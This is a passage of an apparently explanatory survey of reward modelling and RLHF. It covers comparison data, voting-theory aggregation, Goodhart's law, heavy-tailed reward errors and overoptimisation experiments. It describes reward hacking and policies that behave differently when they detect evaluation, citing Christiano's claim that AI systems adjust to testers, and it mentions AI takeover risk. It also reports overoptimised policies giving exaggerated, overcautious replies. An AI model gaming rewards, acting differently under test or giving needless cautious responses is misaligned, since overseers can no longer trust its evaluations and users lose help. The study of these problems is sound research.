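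Of the three, IRPM has the most independent test. Song and colleagues used its scores to train general-purpose models, then measured the results on multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Training on the correct answers, with four times as much data, had given 66.6% and 43.4% respectively. These gains were on questions where correctness is easy to define, not on the open-ended writing for which developers most need judges.

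IRPM also needed substantially less computation. With eight answers per prompt, it produced eight scores, while RRM, a judge that compares pairs, made 32 comparisons. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but training the policy with it took 61 hours less. To beat RM-R1 on MMLU-Pro, however, IRPM had to average four scores for each answer, which for eight answers means 32 scores, as many judgements as RRM made. Single scores are also coarser. The largest IRPM judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of test pairs.

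### Comparisons and ratings on matched data

IRPM shows that comparisons can train a judge that gives ratings. It is harder to test whether developers should collect comparisons or ratings, because most datasets contain only one. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers. Three to five people rated both answers in each pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether the difference was slight, moderate or large. The researchers dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference, and kept about 7,100.

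"HelpSteer2-Preference: Complementing Ratings with Preferences" fitted one kind of reward model to helpfulness ratings and another to pairwise comparisons, and tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known or judged to be better. The ratings model scored 93.0, and the comparison model scored 91.5 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised the comparison model's score to 92.7, about the same as the ratings model's.

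Wang and colleagues got their best results by first fitting a model to the ratings and then continuing to train it on the comparisons, which gave 93.7. Extrapolating the second stage's change to the model's weights raised the score to 94.1. Training in the reverse order gave only 92.2. When they used preferences derived from the ratings in the second stage instead of real comparisons, the score was 92.9, no better than before that stage. Comparisons seem to add information where ratings are too coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

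The ratings and comparisons agreed much more closely than in Bansal and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of preference. This may be partly because the same people gave both, one straight after the other. The differences in RewardBench scores are small, and the researchers chose which versions to report by their scores on that same benchmark, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the scores make it appear.

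RewardBench is only partly independent of automated judges, because GPT-4 decided some of its correct answers. On the benchmark's hardest chat questions, the combined model scored 85.7 and a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4. Wang and colleagues split these questions by whether people or GPT-4 had decided the correct answer. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions people had decided, but Skywork, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4, led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those GPT-4 had decided.

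## Mathematical arguments about what comparisons reveal and where optimisation fails

Reward models, DPO and tournaments all start from a list of which output won each comparison. Researchers can use mathematics to work out what they could learn from such a list even if it were endless, and what happens to true quality when developers train a policy hard on scores that are partly wrong.

### Differences, not grades

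As the Bradley-Terry formula implies, comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Add any amount *c*(*x*) to the scores of all answers to prompt *x*, and the predicted choices stay the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Liu and colleagues say that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Collecting more comparisons does not help distinguish the shifted scores from the unshifted ones, because both give every possible record the same probability.

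The unknown term *c*(*x*) does not affect the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective. It multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. The term does matter to anyone who reads the scores as grades. They cannot tell from the scores that both answers to a prompt were bad, and a higher average on cooking questions than on medical ones need not mean that the cooking answers are better.

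The fitted score gap between two outputs depends on the judges as well as the outputs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the formula assumes each output has a fixed value, and each judge adds a personal bias to each value and picks the larger total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution of fixed width, and scores are measured in units of that width. If hurried judges make the distribution twice as wide, an answer that used to win 73% of comparisons wins 62%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 although neither answer has changed.

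Reward models also work with very little data per output. When Sun and colleagues wrote, Arena had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward model's training set, each output appears in only one. That gives *N*/2 comparisons for *N* outputs, while estimating a separate score for each output would take at least on the order of *N* log *N*. The reward model can use fewer because it gives similar texts similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that its scores converge to the true ones, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. They assume that the logistic noise model is correct, that value varies smoothly with a known numerical representation of the text, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The "true" scores are the values underlying the judges' choices, so they include any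 mistakes the judges share.

### When the right order is enough

Some uses of a reward model need even less than differences. A developer who samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to be in the right order. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. For any two outputs, the learned scores r̂ and the true scores *r* must satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

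Squaring a set of positive scores, or applying any other increasing function, leaves their order and therefore the chosen answer unchanged. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is sufficient to get the order right, but not necessary. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier instead, which labels each output "won" or "lost" without considering the opponent and uses its confidence that an output won as the score. Their method also makes a weaker assumption about judges, that people choose correctly more often when the true gap between outputs is larger.

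Under that assumption, a model that predicts the recorded judgements well enough will usually also order the true values correctly. However, the theorem only applies to a model that matches more than 85% of the judgements, and InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72%. The conclusion may still hold for ordinary chat data, but this proof doesn't establish it.

Sun and colleagues tested their ideas in more than 12,000 runs and found the classifier a workable alternative. They used existing reward models in place of human judges, and the test was to pick the best of several sampled answers, which requires only ranking the answers correctly.

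The KL-penalised training described earlier depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose two reward models rank three answers in the same order, but one scores them 0, 1 and 2 and the other scores them 0, 1 and 10. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the best answer's odds against the second-best by *e*, or 2.7, under the first model and by *e*^9, or about 8,100, under the second. The gaps also determine whether a policy should accept slightly worse answers to many prompts in return for much better answers to a few. A developer who replaces Bradley-Terry scores with a classifier's confidence therefore changes what PPO optimises, even if every pair stays in the same order.

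The same paper proposes that judges compare answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality than two answers to one prompt, so judges should make fewer mistakes. In one calculation with normally distributed quality, quadrupling the variance raises the share of correct judgements from 67% to 78%. These comparisons would also link the scores for different prompts, leaving one unknown constant overall instead of one for each prompt. But the proposal assumes that a person can compare a good recipe with mediocre legal advice on a single scale of quality.

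### A vote among judges who disagree

The assumptions so far treat disagreement as noise around one true value. People also disagree because they want different things, and the training data usually don't record who made which judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by its average probability of beating the other candidates.

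Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer reduces the loss. Setting that slope to zero gives, for each output *y*,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]}_{\text{actual average win rate}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]}_{\text{predicted average win rate}},$$

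where *z* is a random candidate. The right-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises. An output with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse is also true. The proof supposes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each output any score at all, and pairs drawn at random from one pool of candidates.

#### A mild majority and a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content.

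| | Value to well-off users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that explains the grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Answer that leaves it out | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

Explaining the grant is better on average, because the minority gains far more than the majority loses. But if everyone picks the answer that is worth more to them, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores that answer higher by log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies its odds against the other answer by 4^10, or about a million. A model fitted to ratings by least squares would have learned the average values, 6.0 with the grant and 4.8 without it, if both groups used the scale in the same way.

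This example would be less severe if the judges were inconsistent. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, well-off users with a gap of 1 pick the answer without the grant 73% of the time, and that answer wins 58% of all comparisons. With a gap of 0.3, they would pick it only 57% of the time, its overall share would drop to 46%, and the answer with the grant would win. People with weak preferences contradict each other and themselves, and pooled comparisons reflect the weakness of their preferences only through that inconsistency.

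Theorists measure the loss by distortion, the ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value a method delivers in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report bounds in terms of η, which describes how reliably each judge picks the answer they value more. For a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward, distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. These bounds apply to the worst possible population and don't measure how far typical chatbot users are from it.

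#### Sensitivity to the pool of candidates

With three or more answers, the Borda rule can also rank one answer above another that most judges prefer. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most judges prefer A to both B and C, but everyone prefers B to C, so B has a higher average win rate than A and is ranked first.

| Candidates in the pool | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher score |
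|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A |
| A, B and C | 60% | 70% | B |
| Four paraphrases of A, plus B and C | 54% | 52% | A |

Adding C moves B above A, even though nobody ranks C first. Adding paraphrases of A reverses the order again, though no judge's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues stress this weakness because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the pool depends on how the developer sampled them.

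Judges can also gain by lying under this rule. If the 60% who want A all claim to prefer C to B, B's average in the three-answer pool falls from 70% to 40%, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that judges who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors may not want to influence the model, but people who send feedback on a public chatbot might.

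Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many opponents they beat. In the three-answer pool, this apparent data-cleaning step would reverse the outcome and put A first.

#### The proposals and the replies

Defenders of the Borda rule can use the same example. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of judges put A last. Borda favours answers that few people object to, which may be a sensible aim for a chatbot with very diverse users. Critics reply that aiming for broad acceptability favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

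To handle duplicate answers, the survey describes a weighted version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives each answer less weight when many others are similar to it. If four paraphrases of A together count as one answer, B stays ahead. The method requires a numerical measure of how similar two answers are, so the developer has to decide when two answers say the same thing.

Another proposal is the maximal lottery, the voting theorists' name for the equilibrium policy of Nash learning. It achieves the η/2 limit, and exact copies of an answer don't affect it, though near-copies still can. But when one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so it would give A in the three-answer pool and leave out the grant in the college example. A method with the best possible worst case can still fail to protect a minority with a strong preference, because no method can detect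 that strength from one comparison per person.

Measuring how strongly people prefer an answer takes more information from each judge than a single comparison. If a population splits evenly over two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may feel strongly each way. One comparison per person gives 50% in both cases. Asking each person twice distinguishes the two cases, because indifferent people often switch answers and committed ones rarely do. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per judge can recover the whole mix of preferences, under certain conditions on how values depend on the features of an answer. They also mention that the time a judge takes to decide can hint at the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues asked people how much better the preferred answer was, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

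Some researchers propose replacing the single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each output, where a wide spread can indicate hidden context. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which reward helpfulness and others the refusal of harmful requests. The model detected the conflict without labels showing which set each comparison came from. Penalising outputs with a wide spread also made it much less likely to favour answers that comply with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. Other proposals fit several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the disagreement among judges. A chatbot could then show more than one answer or match the answer to the user. Someone still has to decide which views get their own model, and tailoring answers to each user may reinforce that user's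 existing beliefs.

Even when everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model can score the preferred answer lower. This can't happen when scores are unrestricted, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for all outputs. A theorem in the survey constructs cases of such reversals, and its simplest version covers models that are linear in fixed features. The theorem doesn't show how common these cases are.

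Voting theory takes people's preferences as the standard of success, so a voter in it cannot be mistaken. A judge can.

### The same error in training and evaluation

A small model puts numbers on the gaps between true quality, judged quality and learned reward. Let *T* be an output's true quality, *B* the judge's bias and *E* the reward model's own error. Judged quality is *T* + *B*, and the learned reward is

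$$R=T+B+E.$$

Suppose that across the outputs a policy might produce, the three parts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The learned reward then has a variance of 2. For independent normal variables, each part's expected share of a high total equals its share of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid R]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,R=\frac{1}{2}R,\qquad \mathbb{E}[T+B\mid R]=\frac{1.5}{2}R.$$

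An output chosen for a learned reward of 2 has an expected judged quality of 1.5 and an expected true quality of 1. Fresh comparisons by the same judge would show the developer that the reward model had overstated the gain by 0.5, because *E* does not affect the judge's opinion. The other 0.5 is *B*, which stays hidden because it raises the new judgements as much as it raised the old ones.

More training data would make the problem harder to see. Suppose the developer collects so many comparisons that *E* disappears, and again picks an output that scores higher than 92% of the others. The output's learned reward and expected judged quality are now both 1.73, so the evaluation matches the reward exactly. Its expected true quality has improved to 1.15, but the hidden overstatement has grown from 0.5 to 0.58.

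A second judge helps only to the extent that their bias differs from the first judge's. If the two biases are independent, the second judge's expected verdict on the original output is 1, the true value. If the biases are equally large but have a correlation of 0.8, the expected verdict is 1.4, which reveals only 0.1 of the hidden 0.5. InstructGPT's second group of contractors came from the same vendors as the first, so their biases may have been closer to the correlated case than to independence.

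The model is too favourable to optimisation. In it, true quality rises by half a point for every point of learned reward, however far training goes, so optimisation never does harm. This result depends on assuming independence and a normal distribution, and real outputs may not satisfy either assumption.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It covers several mechanisms, which differ in how much damage they do.

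Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, occurs when the error in a score is independent of quality. Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the output's favour, so the chosen output is worse than its score suggests, though usually still better than average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be more helpful up to a page and less helpful beyond it, but a reward model trained only on short answers will keep rewarding length. Controlled experiments have measured declines in quality under heavy optimisation.

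In causal Goodhart, the judge relies on a sign of quality that does not produce quality. Careful writers cite sources, so web addresses suggest care, but a policy can add them without taking any care. For example, Bai and colleagues' workers preferred responses with dead links. The sign can also be negatively correlated with quality. Suppose that judges prefer definite claims but such claims are more often wrong, so that *B* has a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1.2 with *T*, while *E* stays as before. At a learned reward of 2, expected judged quality is then 1.09 and expected true quality is −0.36, so further training would raise the win rate while lowering true quality.

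Adversarial Goodhart requires a system that responds to the measurement itself. A policy that has learned what its evaluators look for can produce those features whenever it detects an evaluation. Developers then cannot estimate *B* once and subtract it, as they could if it were a fixed habit of the judge.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Developers rely on the KL penalty to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it can do so depends on how rare extreme errors are. They write the learned reward as true utility plus an error, which in the notation above is *B* + *E*. An error *X* has a heavy tail if

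$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

meaning that large values die out more slowly than under any exponential curve. A normal distribution has a light tail. A distribution in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*² has a heavy one.

The argument compares what an extreme score costs with what it earns. Suppose the starting model's outputs have a learned reward above *t* with probability *q*. A new policy raises this probability to α and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

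$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

If α = 10/*t*, the extreme outputs add at least 10 points to the average reward. The table shows what is needed to gain those points with a heavy tail, *q* = 1/*t*², and with a light, exponential tail, *q* = *e*^(−*t*).

| Extreme reward *t* | Share of extreme outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
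|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the same gain in average reward takes less KL divergence as the outputs get stranger. The policy in the last row behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so its users notice no improvement, even though its average reward is far higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any target average while staying within any KL limit above zero. If true utility has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, average reward can grow without bound while utility is no better than the starting model's. The paper's title refers to this result. With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in reward.

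A similar result holds if a developer discards every output with a learned reward below some threshold. Suppose true quality is normal with variance 1, and the chance that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for *x* above 1. The remaining outputs have an expected true quality of 0.84 at a threshold of 3, 0.21 at a threshold of 10, and 0.02 at a threshold of 100. Moderate selection raises true quality, but at high thresholds almost all the remaining outputs pass because of large errors. In the all-normal example with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, by contrast, outputs above a threshold of 10 would have an average true quality of at least 5.

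The reassuring theorems need more assumptions. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, and the example of definite but wrong claims shows how much the result can change when it does.

The alarming theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training would find one. In the last row of the table, the starting model produces an extreme output once in ten billion samples, so a training run might never encounter one to reinforce. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalised training the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which would allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler and colleagues' adjustable penalty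 did. Once rare extreme outputs supply most of the reward, a policy can gain more by making them more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. This part of the argument rests on a toy model, not a proof. Capping each output's reward rules out the heavy tail, and IPO does this by rewarding win probabilities.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the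 average reward by less than 0.03.

Both models are therefore consistent with light tails, so the catastrophic case probably doesn't describe them. But the test covers the total reward, and only suggests that the error within it also has a light tail. A light tail also doesn't show how large *B* is. A reward model can have no extreme errors and still give a confident wrong answer the higher score every time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

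### A warning from one of the method's originators

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that trained neural networks on human comparisons, now argues that the gap between reward and intention is dangerous. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosted. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), both researchers called RLHF a temporary fix because training gives a system an incentive to score highly but does not teach it to help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

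In the notation above, a policy that aims at *T* and one that aims at *T* + *B* earn similar rewards where the judge's bias is small. Comparisons on those tasks can't distinguish the two policies, even though they may act very differently where the bias is large. Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, adversarial Goodhart is already a practical problem for evaluation.

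Christiano's forecast goes much further than the mathematics. He opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and no one could stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his estimate that this is "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. No theorem about reward error can produce that probability, because it depends on how quickly AI advances, how companies and governments respond, and what goals training produces. Christiano's part in inventing RLHF gives him no special evidence about the first two.

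In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing the task, will help for the next few generations of models. For systems far more capable than people, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping them under control.

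## Controlled experiments with an independent measure of quality

Heavy optimisation can lower quality in theory, but developers can't use the theorems to work out when the decline begins. Researchers have looked for that point by training a policy against one signal and scoring its outputs with another.

### Summaries under heavier optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2020. They trained summarisation policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Judges compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but the judges liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences. The experiment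 used an earlier reward model than the project's main results did.

The project's reward models were known to be biased towards longer summaries. Judges had made small edits to improve some summaries. When the improved version was shorter, the largest policy-sized reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The same project tested ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the judges about 57% of the time. On pairs from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. The reward model still predicted the judges' choices on these pairs 62% of the time, so the judges were not just guessing. A metric that can tell poor summaries from fair ones may therefore be unable to tell good ones apart. The researchers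 also sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model to select summaries.

The judges in these tests came from the same workforce that supplied the training comparisons, so any mistakes they shared about the summaries went undetected.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the rise and fall of quality precisely takes far more human judgements than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs according to which output it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of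 these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* outputs from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from the starting model follows from *n* alone:

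$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation. A larger α makes the initial gains faster, and a larger β makes the gains end sooner. Each method has its own α and β.

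The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Outputs sampled, *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 outputs is worse here than choosing from ten, even though the chosen output has a higher learned reward. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55, and the whole gain has disappeared by about 403.

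Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The peak rules out independent, normally distributed errors, which would be harmless. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

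### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and the larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

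More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, while training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. A developer who stops early still has to know where the gold score peaks, which can't be identified from the learned reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method doesn't indicate a safe limit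 for the other.

They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their argument treats optimisation as picking the best from a set of normally distributed outputs. The best of *m* such outputs lies about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of 2*M*. Combining this with a similar limit from the KL divergence *K*, they prove that the expected gain is at most

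$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and *p* is the share of outputs that would be relevant answers to a given prompt. The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, and whether or not the labels are noisy. It implies that a developer should let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

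To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached each time, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Over that range, √(log *M*) rises by only 40%, so 500 times as many comparisons produced a modest improvement.

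The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log *M*). For the larger reward models, the square root fitted better. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The gains may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. They tested best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled outputs that imitates ideal KL-penalised training, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

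### A second reward model as the check

A developer without a gold model can get a warning of overoptimization from comparisons already collected. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. When the two models' scores diverged, the model used in training gave the higher score, because the policy had learned to exploit peculiarities of that model that the other did not share.

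Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, while policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the largest. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust when they measured quality with a gold model, which makes the finding more credible.

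Agreement between the models trained on the two halves is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because both models may fail in the same way. When they asked people to compare snapshots of their policies taken during training, the improvement in Elo points did not match the reward model's predictions.

An earlier stage of the project shows how two halves of a dataset could share a fault. Some policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive message, such as urging users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to overoptimising for harmlessness. The workers who produced the harmlessness data had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations contained few very good replies to harmful requests. If those comparisons had been split between two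 reward models, both would have had few such replies to train on.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the gap between winner and loser is wide enough. For each method they tried seven values of β, which sets how far the policy can move from its starting point. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

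Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies allowed to diverge most did best after only a quarter of the training data, and training on the rest made them worse. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less vulnerable than DPO, as its fixed target would suggest, and the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the curve's general shape but not its specific formula.

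The decline has a different cause than in ordinary RLHF. A DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset, so it leaves the probability of all other answers largely unconstrained. Suppose one judge prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and no one has seen answer C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. That policy could give A and B 50% each, or it could give them 1% each and C 98%. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

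For DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had little or no relation to the training loss or to how accurately the policy's implied scores predicted human choices. Penalising long answers changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. A developer using these methods therefore needs an outside measure of quality just as much as one using a reward model.

GPT-4's verdicts were separate from the training comparisons, so they could show that the policies had stopped improving by another judge's standard, but not that the best-scoring summaries were the most accurate.

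### Repeated rounds and refreshed reward models

Bai and colleagues tested whether collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps when the amount of data stays constant. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from their early models, and another on an equally large set, two-thirds of which came from newer systems, including policies already trained with RLHF. Workers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come merely from having more data. However, the test still measured quality by the preferences of the same workforce that made the training comparisons.

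Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds share a total distance *d*, each round begins where the last one stopped, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k.$$

With the invented values used earlier for reinforcement learning, covering the distance to the peak in two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score from 0.74 to 1.25. Using four rounds would raise it to 1.76, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two.

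In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In each round, the gold model compared new outputs for 1,000 instructions. After the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero when the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds they stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained in every version of the procedure.

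Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it then had four times as much data by the end. Versions that kept the amount of data constant, by using only the latest comparisons or a sample from every round, also improved greatly on the first round. As in Bai and colleagues' experiment, fresh comparisons helped, and having more comparisons helped further.

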